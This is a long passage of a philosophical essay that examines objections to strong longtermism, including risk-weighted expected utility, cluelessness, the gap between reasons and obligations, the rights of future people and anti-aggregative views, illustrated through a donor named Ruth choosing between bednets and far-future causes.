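Expected value gives no special weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that morality does not require us to maximise expected value, even if we care only about total happiness. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip is better in expectation, 50 to 49, but it seems quite rational to prefer the first.

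Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this preference. Ordinary expected value weights the best outcome by its probability. Buchak's theory first applies a function to the probability of doing at least that well, and any weight the best outcome loses goes to the worse ones. If the function raises probabilities to the power 1.5, a chance of 0.5 becomes about 0.35, and Sheila values the gamble at roughly 35 species.

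Pettigrew applies this to a simple model of humanity's future, in which one unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy life. By far the most likely future is mediocre, or happy but fairly short, and there is a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century. The result depends on two extreme futures, one of bliss and one of misery, in which ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years.

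| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Risk-weighted contribution (power 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | about −1.5 × 10¹² |

The happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the miserable one under expected value, but risk-weighting reverses this, so that the miserable future counts for about five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction raises the probability of both futures by the same proportion, so in this model a moderately risk-averse person should prefer extinction to come sooner. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the value theory or the consequentialism that led to it, and takes no position on whether they should.

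The argument may apply even to people who are not risk-averse. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous pitch. All eight agree about how good each outcome would be, but three would rather turn back and five would go on. It seems that she should turn back, because going on could seriously injure people who would not have accepted the risk. If decisions that affect others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, any donor may have to be cautious on behalf of future people. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew reports Mogensen's objection that Buchak's reasons for a principle of this kind fit badly with total utilitarianism.

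Greaves and MacAskill claim the opposite, that risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism because longtermist projects reduce the risk of catastrophe. The disagreement is mostly about which outcome is worst. A cautious person will pay to prevent extinction if that is the worst outcome, but if a billion years of misery is worse, they will pay to prevent that instead and may regard survival itself as a gamble. Pettigrew's result also depends on what the donation does. At the power of 1.5, the result reverses fairly quickly if the donation makes the future better as well as more likely, though it is more robust at higher powers. Much of the AI safety work that Greaves and MacAskill have in mind aims to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a badly governed civilisation of machines, so risk aversion could favour that work while counting against asteroid detection.

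This affects the first premise because the premise needs a single answer about which options are near-best, and there may be more than one reasonable way to rank the same prospects. If Ruth's attitude to risk is reasonable and makes the longtermist option worse than the nets, the enormous difference in expected value may not give her more reason to choose the longtermist option.

### Not knowing which way the effects will go

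So far, Ruth has known roughly how likely each outcome was. Another group of objections, usually called *cluelessness*, is based on the claim that nobody can estimate the far-future effects of their actions.

The simplest version applies to every action. If Ruth drives to the shops, she slightly delays other drivers, who get home a little later and may conceive different children than they otherwise would have. Over centuries, the effects could matter far more than anything she bought. But she has no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, so they plausibly cancel out when she compares her options. Greaves and MacAskill accept this and say that AI safety spending is different, because it is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

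Greaves and MacAskill take more seriously the worry that we may not have thought of the considerations that matter most. A medieval donor who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably never have considered speeding up the scientific revolution. They reply that we can include "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" as a catch-all in our calculations and still choose rationally on the evidence we have. This is a good defence of the donor's rationality, but it is harder to believe that, given the evidence of the time, the donor would have acted wrongly by feeding the hungry instead of paying peaceful missionaries.

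Historical research also suggests that large effects often fade. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) cites studies that found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas of Japan and Vietnam that suffered most and least from American bombing half a century earlier. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad argues that for many decisions the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows, and that possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. Any duty to pursue a far-future advantage weakens as that advantage shrinks.

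This is good evidence against assuming that any large intervention will have effects that last for centuries. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a species cannot recover from extinction the way a city can recover from a bomb. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill chose examples of actions that could affect which *persistent state* the world enters, meaning a condition that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered it. Thorstad agrees that there are exceptions, and thinks the American programme to track large asteroids may well have been one.

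Perhaps we are not entitled to precise probabilities. Many philosophers represent deep uncertainty by a set of probability assignments, and one option is then better than another only if it has higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose that, on some reasonable assignments, giving $100 to AI safety does as much expected good as saving 100 lives, while on others it does as much expected harm as killing 100 people, because it might speed up a dangerous technology. Then the gift is neither better nor worse than buying nets, and the two are not equally good either. The stakes may be enormous, but there is no fact about which option is near-best, so the first premise does not require Ruth to choose either.

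Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, offers a quick response to the worry that we are clueless about long-run effects. Chappell argues that we should give some credence to the view that we are clueless and some to the view that things like good government and avoiding nuclear war tend to be good in the long run. Cluelessness contributes nothing to the expected value, so the second view decides the matter. In a comment under the post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this works only if cluelessness amounts to a precise estimate of zero. If being clueless instead means that our estimates range from −100 to +100 lives, and we give that view 90 percent of our credence and a view on which the benefit is 50 lives the other 10 percent, the combined range is −85 to +95, which still includes large harms as well as large benefits.

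Greaves and MacAskill claim that no reasonable set of probability assignments would include one on which AI safety spending saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than that 0.001 is unreasonable as a single estimate. To defeat the objection from imprecision, they would also have to exclude every assignment on which the spending does more harm than good. That seems easier for some projects, such as stockpiling food in case of an asteroid impact, than for work that might also advance the technology it is supposed to make safe.

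People's dislike of unknown odds raises a related worry. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball prefer an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones to an urn with an unknown mixture. Bednets resemble the first urn because their odds are better known. But suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and someone offers you a free bet that pays $100 if the ball drawn from an urn of your choice is black. Someone who dislikes unknown odds should choose the unknown urn again, because one of the two bets is then sure to win. Greaves and MacAskill use this case to argue that an altruist should care about how uncertain the state of the world is rather than how uncertain their own contribution is. Humanity's prospects are already extremely uncertain, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes those prospects more uncertain.

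### Is a small credence in a vast future enough?

Even the restricted estimate makes the strong assumption that humanity will survive for a million years if it avoids catastrophe this century. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, people who survived this one could expect only about four more. For the future to be vast, the risk has to fall dramatically and stay low. According to what philosophers call the *time of perils* hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon become very low for a very long time. If it fell from 20 percent this century to 0.002 percent in every later one, survivors could expect about 50,000 more centuries.

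Thorstad had argued earlier that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that high risk may therefore count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell replied that "probably false" is not enough. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent and give the hypothesis only a 1 percent chance of being true.

Expected further centuries: (0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 50,000) ≈ 504.

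Nearly all of the expected future comes from the hypothesis that we think is almost certainly false. Showing that the expected stakes are low would require showing that this hypothesis has a negligible probability, unless an equally large possibility offsets it. Wilkinson also sides with Chappell and finds Chappell's earlier reply to Thorstad persuasive.

The point about expected value is correct, but Thorstad disputes the basis for the 1 percent. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, he argues, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would assign it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they exclude one another. The time of perils hypothesis combines the strong claims that risk is very high now, will drop by four or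 five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks this combination needs extensive argument before it deserves a probability of even 1 percent.

The carols are a poor comparison. The philosopher David Mathers pointed out in the discussion of Thorstad's post that many people want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas almost nobody wants endless carols. There are also many more ways for risk to become low than for everyone to end up tied to a chair. Chappell added that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting probabilities as the default and demand extensive argument from anyone who starts with different ones. He also complained that Thorstad had misread the 1 percent figure, which he had used to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who consider the hypothesis negligible.

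A modest credence in a very long future also doesn't require extreme confidence about any particular century. Suppose that, if humanity survives to century *N*, its risk of extinction in that century is 1 in *N*. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is 1 in 10,000. These probabilities fall so slowly that the expected number of centuries is infinite. A commenter under Chappell's post, tobycrisford, first argued that small credences in vast futures were implicitly overconfident, then withdrew the objection after working this out. But most of that infinite expectation comes from survival times that are almost certain not to happen, so the example won't reassure anyone who worries about fanaticism.

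Thorstad's better argument is that longtermists can make this move only a limited number of times, because each time they answer an objection by saying that a 1 percent credence is enough, they divide the expected benefit by about a hundred. On the restricted estimate, $100 for AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. If we have only a 1 percent credence in the million-year future, the expected benefit falls to about one life, which is still 40 times the benefit of spending the money on bednets. If we also have only a 1 percent credence that the spending reduces risk at all, the benefit falls to 0.01 lives, and bednets do more good. On the main estimate, AI safety would still do more good than bednets after six such reductions, but only because that estimate already relies on small credences in enormous populations.

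The first premise is harder to satisfy than this comparison with bednets suggests. It requires very high stakes, so the longtermist option must remain more than slightly ahead after all the reductions. Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, in a chapter that Chappell quotes, report that some longtermists think the best longtermist projects are at most ten times as valuable as the best near-term ones, while others think they are at least 10,000 times as valuable. After a single reduction by a factor of a hundred, a project that had been 10,000 times as valuable would still be 100 times as valuable. One that had been ten times as valuable would be worth a tenth as much as the near-term alternative, so the first premise would give someone who began with that estimate no duty to choose it.

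## Reasons that favour an act without requiring it

Suppose Ruth accepts that the epidemic work is far better than the nets. She can still ask why that should oblige her to fund it. Mogensen thinks the stakes-sensitivity argument relies on a simple picture of how value leads to obligation, which has three steps:

- From value to reason: if an outcome is morally valuable, there is a moral reason to bring it about, and the strength of that reason is proportional to the value.
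- From reason to "ought": if no sufficiently strong reason favours doing something else, one morally ought to bring the outcome about.
- From "ought" to obligation: if one morally ought to bring it about, one is obliged to.

The epidemic work saves 1,000 people in expectation and the nets save two. If all three steps hold, Ruth's reason to fund the epidemic work is 500 times as strong as her reason to fund the nets. She then ought to fund the epidemic work, and so is obliged to, unless her attachment to malaria work makes up the difference.

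Philosophers have rejected each of these steps, with different consequences for the 2021 argument. Its first premise is a claim about what one ought to do, so it is doubtful if value gives no reason, or if a strong and unopposed reason gives no "ought". But someone who denies only that "ought" implies obligation can accept the whole argument and still hold that Ruth does nothing wrong by buying nets.

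### Breaking the chain

Michael Tooley thought that adding people with good lives makes the world better, but that nobody has a moral reason to add them. For Tooley, a moral reason to do something makes it *prima facie* obligatory, meaning obligatory unless something outweighs it. A reason to have happy children would then be a duty to have them, other things being equal, and he wanted to avoid that conclusion. Mogensen finds it more plausible to keep the reason and deny that it obliges anyone. Tooley's view doesn't help Ruth, because everyone she could save is already alive.

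Jonathan Dancy's *enticing reasons* are a problem for inferring that you ought to do something from the fact that you have a reason to do it. An enticing reason counts in favour of an act, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do it, even if there is no reason against it. Such reasons usually concern what would be fun or exciting. If a good band is playing around the corner, you have a reason to walk that way, but if you go straight home you haven't failed to do anything you ought to have done.

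Dancy writes as if moral reasons are never enticing. Mogensen suggests that some might be, such as reasons to do small favours. But enticing reasons are supposed to be too flimsy to support an "ought", and a reason to save 1,000 lives is not flimsy. Enticing reasons would therefore refute the general claim that every unopposed reason yields an "ought", but not the first premise, which applies only when the stakes are very high.

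John Broome doesn't believe in enticing reasons. It seems fine to tell someone who has never eaten a mangosteen that they ought to try one, even if the only reason is that mangosteens are delicious, but it sounds wrong to say that they are *obliged* to. Broome therefore distinguishes what someone ought to do from what they are obliged to do.

This may tell us more about self-interest than about morality. Mogensen points out that it sounds forced to speak of obligations of prudence, however much is at stake. A smoker who stands to lose ten years of life ought to stop, but it is odd to say that she is obliged to. The neighbour who is moving house is a better example for Broome's purposes, because the reason to help is moral and it still seems too strong to call helping an obligation. But little is at stake in that example, and it would be less convincing if the neighbour were in serious danger.

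These distinctions also affect whether there can be personal prerogatives at all. Some consequentialists have argued that there can't be, because there is always a moral reason to promote the good, and wherever there is a moral reason there is a moral requirement. It would follow that nobody is ever free to do less good than they could. *A Defense of Agent-Centered Prerogatives* responds that a moral reason can be decisive without grounding a requirement. It also accepts that a defence of prerogatives has to leave room for some duties to help other people. Greaves and MacAskill could accept both points, since they need the connection between reasons and requirements to hold only where the stakes are very high and the prerogatives minor.

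### A rescue, a lunch and an afternoon of video games

Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of strength a reason can have is more useful to Ruth. A reason's *justifying strength* is its power to make an act permissible when it would otherwise be wrong. Its *requiring strength* is its power to make an act wrong when it would otherwise be permissible. Gert thinks a reason can have more of one than the other.

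Mogensen illustrates this with three ways to spend an afternoon. You could try to save someone's life at great risk to your own, keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, or stay at home playing video games. Most people would make the following judgements about each pair:

- You may attempt the rescue rather than keep the promise.
- You may play video games rather than attempt the rescue.
- You may not play video games rather than keep the promise.

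These judgements are puzzling if every reason has a single strength and you may choose one option over another only when the reasons for it are at least as strong. The reasons for video games would have to be at least as strong as the reasons for the rescue, which would have to be at least as strong as the reasons for the lunch. You would then be permitted to play video games instead of going to lunch.

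The puzzle disappears if we distinguish justifying strength from requiring strength. Suppose you may choose one option over another when the first option's justifying strength is at least as great as the second's requiring strength. The numbers here are made up, but any numbers in the same order would give the same result.

| Option | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the risky rescue | 100 | 2 |
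| Keep the lunch promise | 10 | 10 |
| Play video games | 3 | 0 |

Rescue rather than lunch: 100 is more than 10, so this is permissible.

Video games rather than rescue: 3 is more than 2, so this is permissible.

Video games rather than lunch: 3 is less than 10, so this is wrong.

"Permissible to do this rather than that" is therefore not transitive. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to attempt a dangerous rescue that could save a life. You may also stay on the sofa rather than attempt the rescue. But you may not stay on the sofa rather than keep the promise.

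Gert also thinks some reasons have justifying strength but no requiring strength. Self-interest often seems to work this way. It can justify declining to help someone when helping would require a great sacrifice, but hardly anyone would say you had acted immorally if you neglected your own interests when you had nothing else worthwhile to do. Mogensen concludes that if there are purely justifying reasons, either the step from reason to "ought" or the step from "ought" to obligation must fail, though we can't tell which.

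However, the rescue case doesn't refute the first premise, which sets aside choices where the best option requires a great personal sacrifice. The rescue has so little requiring strength because it is so dangerous. If you could save the same life by making a phone call, you would have to stop playing and make it. Ruth's choice isn't dangerous, so the exception doesn't cover it.

Ruth also needs to say more than that requiring strength is *smaller* than justifying strength. Suppose that each life she could save in expectation adds a thousandth of a unit of requiring strength, and that her reasons for buying nets, including her sister's death, have a justifying strength of 5. The epidemic work, which would save 1,000 people in expectation, then has a requiring strength of 1, so she may buy the nets. If it would save 10,000, its requiring strength would be 10, and she would have to fund it.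 On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $10,000 for AI safety does as much good as saving 100 trillion lives.

Requiring strength: 100 trillion ÷ 1,000 = 100 billion.

A small fixed fraction of an enormous number is still enormous, so Ruth can escape the duty however high the stakes go only if requiring strength is zero or approaches a ceiling as the number of lives grows. Mogensen proposes zero only for the value of bringing happy people into existence. Zero is hard to believe for people who are already alive, because it would mean that we never have to save anyone just because saving them would be good. Ruth's remaining option is for requiring strength to approach a ceiling.

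### A duty with limits built in

In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", a chapter in the 2025 collection, Charlotte Unruh argues that beneficence is an *imperfect duty*. A perfect duty, such as the duty to repay a debt, specifies what you must do and for whom. An imperfect duty requires you to do things of a certain kind but leaves you considerable choice about when, how and for whom. On Unruh's account, people should help others "often enough", but they have no general duty to choose whatever is best for others, even when doing so would not be particularly burdensome.

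This directly challenges how widely Greaves and MacAskill say their argument applies. They say that on any plausible non-consequentialist theory, their case about value is enough to establish a corresponding thesis about what we ought to do. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, Unruh thinks that their conditions about side-constraints and prerogatives don't remove the conflict with key deontological commitments. She calls the first premise "constrained utilitarianism".

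Unruh objects to the argument's starting point. Greaves and MacAskill treat beneficence roughly as a claim on everything you have, with exemptions only for hardship. Unruh treats it more as a limited duty. Someone who has fulfilled it doesn't need an exemption from doing more, because they never had a duty to do more. For her, a prerogative is a freedom to decide how to help.

So when helping requires almost no sacrifice, the permission to do less good disappears on the tax model but may remain on the fee model.

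Unruh's view grows out of the work of W. D. Ross, but Ross himself was closer to the tax model. He rejected consequentialism and held that we have several independent duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. One of these was a duty to do good, which he gave no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that, on Ross's view, you must produce the most good you can whenever doing so violates none of your negative duties, such as the duties not to kill or lie. This is more demanding than the first premise because it also applies when the stakes are low. If Ross is right, Ruth has to fund the vaccine project that saves 1,200 people, and would have to even if it saved only 1,001.

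David Wiggins thought this didn't fit Ross's own best objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores "the highly personal character of duty". Wiggins proposed to make beneficence personal too. On his view, a beneficent person helps this neighbour or supports that school because each is worth helping. Beneficence is a template for many particular duties, often non-mandatory ones. Most of them arise from the agent's history, who the beneficiary is, or goals the agent has already adopted, such as promoting education or music.

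Wiggins's account fits Ruth's attachment to bednets very well. Her sister's death gives her a connection with malaria that other donors lack, and on his account this connection would help determine what beneficence calls for from her in the first place.

Richard Yetter Chappell (*In defense of stakes sensitivity*) objects that Unruh relies on the wrong part of Wiggins. Unruh quotes Wiggins's remark that beneficence is limited "by its true nature", but Wiggins was making a separate point there, that beneficence gives us no reason at all to commit atrocities, however good the results. The first premise is compatible with that point. Chappell is right about the quotation, but Unruh needs the personal conception of beneficence, which she can appeal to without the quotation. As Chappell also says, that conception still needs an argument that *most* duties to help arise from the agent's own situation,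 since the other person's need might seem to be enough to create them.

### A button that costs nothing to press

Chappell tests the limited view with a simpler version of the lifeguard case, in which there is only one button and your finger is already on it. You lift your finger without pressing the button. When asked why, you explain that you are personally committed to promoting music, and that saving this person wouldn't have helped with that.

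Nobody would accept this excuse. Chappell concludes that each person's interests give us at least some reason to help them, whatever our projects are, and says he "cannot begin to fathom" a morality that lets us allow people to die for nothing.

The example is a serious problem for the simplest form of the fee model. Someone who has given half her income to charity has surely helped others often enough, yet she must still press the button, even if she pressed a similar one yesterday.

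But Unruh could accept a separate duty of easy rescue and still deny a general duty to do what is best. The music lover helps nobody, whereas Ruth helps two people in expectation and would rather help them than the others. A freedom to choose *whom* to help is much easier to defend than a freedom to choose *whether* to help when helping requires no sacrifice.

In one of Mogensen's cases, a doctor can perform a life-saving operation on either of two patients, one of whom would have a painful recovery and the other a painless one. Saving the patient who would recover painlessly seems to have the better result, and it need not be any harder for the doctor. Yet the doctor is not obliged to choose that patient. If that is right, an option can be better and equally easy without being required.

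But the difference between the doctor's options is small. Chappell's example of a choice between supporting the arts and averting a genocide suggests that people are less free to choose whom to help as the difference grows.

Unruh leaves some room for this. In a passage Chappell quotes, she says that the strength of justifying reasons to help plausibly depends on our commitments, intentions and relationships "in addition to or instead of the number of interests at stake". If these matter *instead of* numbers, a donor with no special connection to either group has no stronger reason to save a million people than one, which is very hard to believe. If they matter *in addition to* numbers, Chappell can treat them as extra reasons on Ruth's side, which a big enough difference in lives may outweigh.

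Unruh could reply that the passage is about justifying strength, which can grow with the number of people while requiring strength levels off. But the ceiling on requiring strength would have to be high enough for the genocide to override a commitment to the arts and low enough for Ruth's sister to override 998 additional lives, and the idea of an imperfect duty doesn't determine where it should be. Another problem is that, above the ceiling, the difference between saving a million people and saving a billion could no longer affect what someone has to do.

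*Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* takes a position between Unruh's and Chappell's, arguing that autonomy permits people to choose between options with different valuable features. This could explain why some people think you may support the arts rather than save one life, even when pressing either button requires no sacrifice from you. But the paper also argues that autonomy gives us no reason to reject the idea that we constantly face reasons of requiring strength to help distant strangers. Ruth would therefore need to show that her two options have different valuable features. Both save lives, so the difference would have to involve her sister.

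None of this weakens duties not to harm people. *Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions Unruh's remark that causing harm is intuitively worse than failing to produce a benefit.

### Caring about people one at a time

Wiggins also objected that people who maximise the good care about a quantity. Chappell replies that someone who cares about each person separately can end up making the same choices. This answers the complaint about motives, because if Ruth funds the epidemic work because each of the 1,000 people matters to her, she isn't treating them as containers for welfare. But it doesn't show that she has to care equally about everyone when she decides where to give, which Wiggins denies in his account of beneficence. A father who reads to his own children every night and never to the children next door doesn't think the neighbours' children matter less. Chappell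 can reply that Ruth's tie to strangers with malaria is much weaker than a parent's tie to a child, and so should be outweighed more easily. That seems right, but it is an argument about how much weight her attachment deserves, which the point about motives doesn't settle.

Chappell extends the argument to people who don't exist yet. We have reason to avoid creating a life of misery, and we can act on this reason for the sake of the person who would have lived it, even though that person will never exist if we succeed. So, he says, we can in principle also create a happy life for the sake of the person who would live it. This shows at most that concern for possible people needn't be abstract. Someone could agree and still think that only the prospect of misery imposes a requirement.

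### What a good person would choose

In his second defence, Chappell stops insisting on duty and appeals instead to the ideal "ought", which guides morally ambitious people. He doubts that moral philosophers all mean the same thing by "requirement". He thinks that, on the best understanding of the word, it is a mistake to discount a reason because it is "non-requiring".

Unruh anticipated this and grants that doing more long-term good may be *better* than doing less near-term good, even if nobody has to do it. But if sacrifices for present and future generations both go beyond the call of duty, then "it is unclear exactly what difference future stakes make". Saving resources for the future becomes one of several ways to fulfil an imperfect duty, and a donor who chooses another way also fulfils it.

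Chappell finds this puzzling, because doing one's duty isn't the only thing that matters. Many people assume that they have more reason to help the near future than the far future. If the argument shows the opposite, the result is surprising and has large practical consequences, whether or not ignoring it is wrong.

Chappell has the stronger argument on this point. A choice that goes beyond duty can still be better or worse, and sometimes the difference creates a duty. Suppose the passer-by outside the burning house decides to go in and can carry out both strangers as easily as one. Staying outside would have been permissible, but leaving one of them behind for no reason would be wrong. Cases like this, which Joe Horton has made familiar in recent moral philosophy, suggest that even if Ruth had no duty to give away $10,000, she might have some duty about where it goes once she has decided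 to give it. But unlike the passer-by who leaves someone behind, she has a reason for her choice, so whether she has such a duty again depends on how much that reason can justify.

Even so, the retreat gives up the requirement that MacAskill and colleagues wanted to establish. A government could accept that an ideally conscientious government would spend far more on preventing pandemics and still deny that its citizens have any grounds for complaint.

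Chappell relies on something like the notion of a requirement himself, although he might say that the loss is small if nobody can explain exactly what a requirement is. When he says that it would be "indecent" to leave the button alone, he means that no decent person could do it, not just that it falls a little short of an ideal. The example would be much weaker if he meant anything less.

Neither defence, then, establishes the duty Greaves and MacAskill want, which is a duty to come close to the best. The buttons example supports a real duty, but not one that demanding. The appeal to moral ambition supports something like the near-best standard, since someone who wants to choose as well as possible won't be satisfied with a project that does 80 percent of the good, but it doesn't show that people are obliged to meet that standard.

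In the comments under his post, Chappell suggests another way to connect value with action. Suppose you believe that you ought to do something, but also that it would be preferable, all things considered, if you didn't. You should then hope you fail, and expect to regret it if you succeed. Chappell thinks this combination is close to incoherent and undermines the authority of the "ought". He specifies that the preference covers the act itself as well as its results, so a deontologist can prefer a world in which five people die to one in which a surgeon kills someone to save them.

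This is a good objection to anyone who says that Ruth *ought* to buy the nets even though it would be preferable for her to fund the epidemic work. It is less effective against Unruh, who only needs to say that Ruth *may* buy them. The passer-by who stays outside the burning house can coherently wish they had been braver even though they did nothing wrong.

### Rights instead of beneficence

Deontologists may do better to base a duty to the future on rights than on beneficence. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us. A general duty to do good is owed to nobody in particular, whereas a right corresponds to a *directed duty*, one owed to the person who holds the right. Someone who violates a directed duty acts wrongly and also wrongs that person.

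In the central example, people today could use their resources to limit the effects of climate change on those who will live in two thousand years, but they use them to give themselves trivial benefits instead. A century later, another generation solves the problem, and nobody in the distant future is harmed. Floris thinks the first generation has still wronged those distant people, because it ignored their claims when it chose.

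People who don't exist seem unable to hold rights now. Floris answers that they count as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist, and compares them to the dead, whose wishes we can still respect or ignore. Floris also holds that being an actual person is more valuable than being an expected one, so the rights of distant people are weaker than ours, other things being equal. Some of their rights can still override some of ours. The result is a moderate longtermism, on which protecting the distant future is one of our most important moral priorities. Floris accepts that this view is incompatible with strong longtermism.

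Unlike the appeal to moral ambition, this approach identifies people whom we wrong if we ignore the future. But it doesn't repair the stakes-sensitivity argument. Floris derives the strength of a right from the status of the person who holds it, and one expected person's status is the same whether a thousand others will live alongside them or a trillion. The size of the future would make our duties stronger only if these people's separate claims added up.

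## Small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few

A donation to protect the far future does most of its expected good by giving a vast number of people a very small chance of something valuable. Greaves and MacAskill add these chances together, and the total makes the stakes very high. Many non-consequentialists think that benefits to different people can't always be added together to decide what someone ought to do. If they are right, there may be no duty to donate, however large the total is.

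### Fifteen minutes of football

The case of Jones, the man getting electric shocks in the transmitter room, comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's version, we can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The World Cup match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get any worse if we wait.

Suppose that leaving Jones there for the hour is as bad as spoiling the match for a million people. With a billion viewers, keeping the match on does a thousand times as much good as freeing him, and we can make that ratio as large as we like by imagining a bigger audience. Leaving the transmitter on requires no personal sacrifice and does nothing to Jones beyond what the accident is already doing, so the 2021 premise seems to imply that we should leave him there.

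A defender could say that Jones has a right to be rescued, and that this right is a serious side-constraint. That would support the first premise but weaken the second, because people dying of malaria seem to have as strong a right to rescue as Jones does. A donor who chose to benefit the far future instead of them would therefore face a serious constraint too.

Not everyone shares Scanlon's intuition that we should rescue Jones at once. Bertram (2006) joked in *Philosophers and the World Cup* that the example fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions. But Mogensen points out that the objection doesn't require a duty to save Jones. If saving him is merely *permissible* no matter how many people are watching, the premise is false.

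### Is it simply better to save him?

One reply is that one person's agony is worse than any number of interrupted football matches. If so, freeing Jones is the best option, and the first premise gives the right answer. A commenter on *Moral categories and consequentialism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes the related claim that the case is not an objection to consequentialism as such.

Mogensen answers with a *spectrum argument*, familiar from the work of Alastair Norcross and Larry Temkin. Suppose we could either free Jones or relieve two people whose pain is a tenth milder than his. Relieving the two seems better, and relieving four people whose pain is a tenth milder again seems better still. If we keep taking a tenth off the pain and doubling the number of people, then after 66 steps there are about 74 quintillion people, each suffering less than a thousandth as much as Jones.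 Suffering that mild may be no worse than missing part of a football match. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, sparing all these people a minor annoyance is better than freeing Jones.

Temkin himself questions whether "better than" is transitive, but Mogensen finds transitivity very hard to deny. Anyone who accepts it has to find a step at which relieving slightly milder pain is no improvement, however many people are helped, and no step looks like a good candidate.

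At each step in the sequence, it seems that we ought to help the larger group. This shows that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is only if "ought to do this rather than that" is transitive, and Kamm and Frick's train cases suggest that it isn't. In those cases, it is wrong to push someone into the train's path to save five others, but not wrong to push a man if the only alternative is to turn the train onto him. The usual objection to pushing is that it sacrifices someone who would otherwise have been safe, and this man wouldn't have been. So the strength of a reason can depend on the alternative.

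Nobody pushes anyone in the spectrum argument, so this explanation doesn't apply to Jones's case. The train cases show only that a chain of "oughts" can break. Someone who thinks we should free Jones still has to explain why it breaks here, and why an annoyance can count against a slightly worse annoyance but not against agony.

### When small claims count

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, sorts the possible explanations by whether they imply that you should save a large enough group of people from a lesser harm instead of saving one person from a serious harm.

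- On a *fully aggregative* view, there always is.
- On a *non-aggregative* view, there never is, because you should satisfy the strongest individual claim however many weaker ones oppose it.
- On a *partially aggregative* view, it depends on how far apart the harms are. Ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

A person has a claim here if one of the options would make them better off, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain. Partially aggregative views add up only claims that are *relevant*, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. This would explain why the chain breaks, since each group's claims are relevant to those of the group before it, but the viewers' claims aren't relevant to Jones's.

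A drawback of this explanation is that if every option in the sequence were available at once, then whichever one you chose, you ought to have chosen another. Heikkinen acknowledges that partially aggregative views have severe problems in complicated cases involving risk or repeated choices.

Philosophers defend these views with arguments as well as intuitions about the football case. One argument is that nobody experiences the sum of many people's annoyances, so the sum gives nobody a strong complaint. Another is that weighing Jones's agony against other people's entertainment would disrespect him. The argument from respect seems stronger, because one can count the people affected without imagining a single person who suffers the total.

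Most of these philosophers make a claim about duty rather than value. They can agree that keeping the match on would be better and still insist that we must free Jones.

Heikkinen also explains convincingly why the first premise seemed so plausible. When someone lies to save ten lives, each of the ten has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. The same is true of the button that averts a genocide. In these examples the total is large because many people each have a great deal at stake, so we can't infer from them what to do when the total is large only because many people are affected. Heikkinen tests that case by imagining that leaving one person to die would ensure that nobody in the history of the universe ever breaks a nail. The total harm avoided might be overwhelming, but few people would think we had a duty to let the person die.

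The obvious fix is to restrict the first premise to stakes that consist of serious harms and benefits to individuals. The premise would then no longer apply to Jones's viewers, but it would still apply to Ruth's choice between nets and epidemic work, where everyone affected could lose their life. It is less clear whether it would still apply to the far future.

### Lisa's foundation and Sarah's bet

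Heikkinen identifies two kinds of conflict between strong longtermism and *anti-aggregative* views, a term that covers both non-aggregative and partially aggregative ones.

In one example, Lisa has $1 million from a will that requires her to spend it on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Longtermist reasoning favours the foundation, and anti-aggregative views favour the dying patient. Heikkinen acknowledges that the 2021 version of strong longtermism may not cover Lisa's choice, because it mainly concerns money that can be spent on any cause. But the example resembles any project that reliably makes a great many lives slightly better, such as an effort to spread good values.

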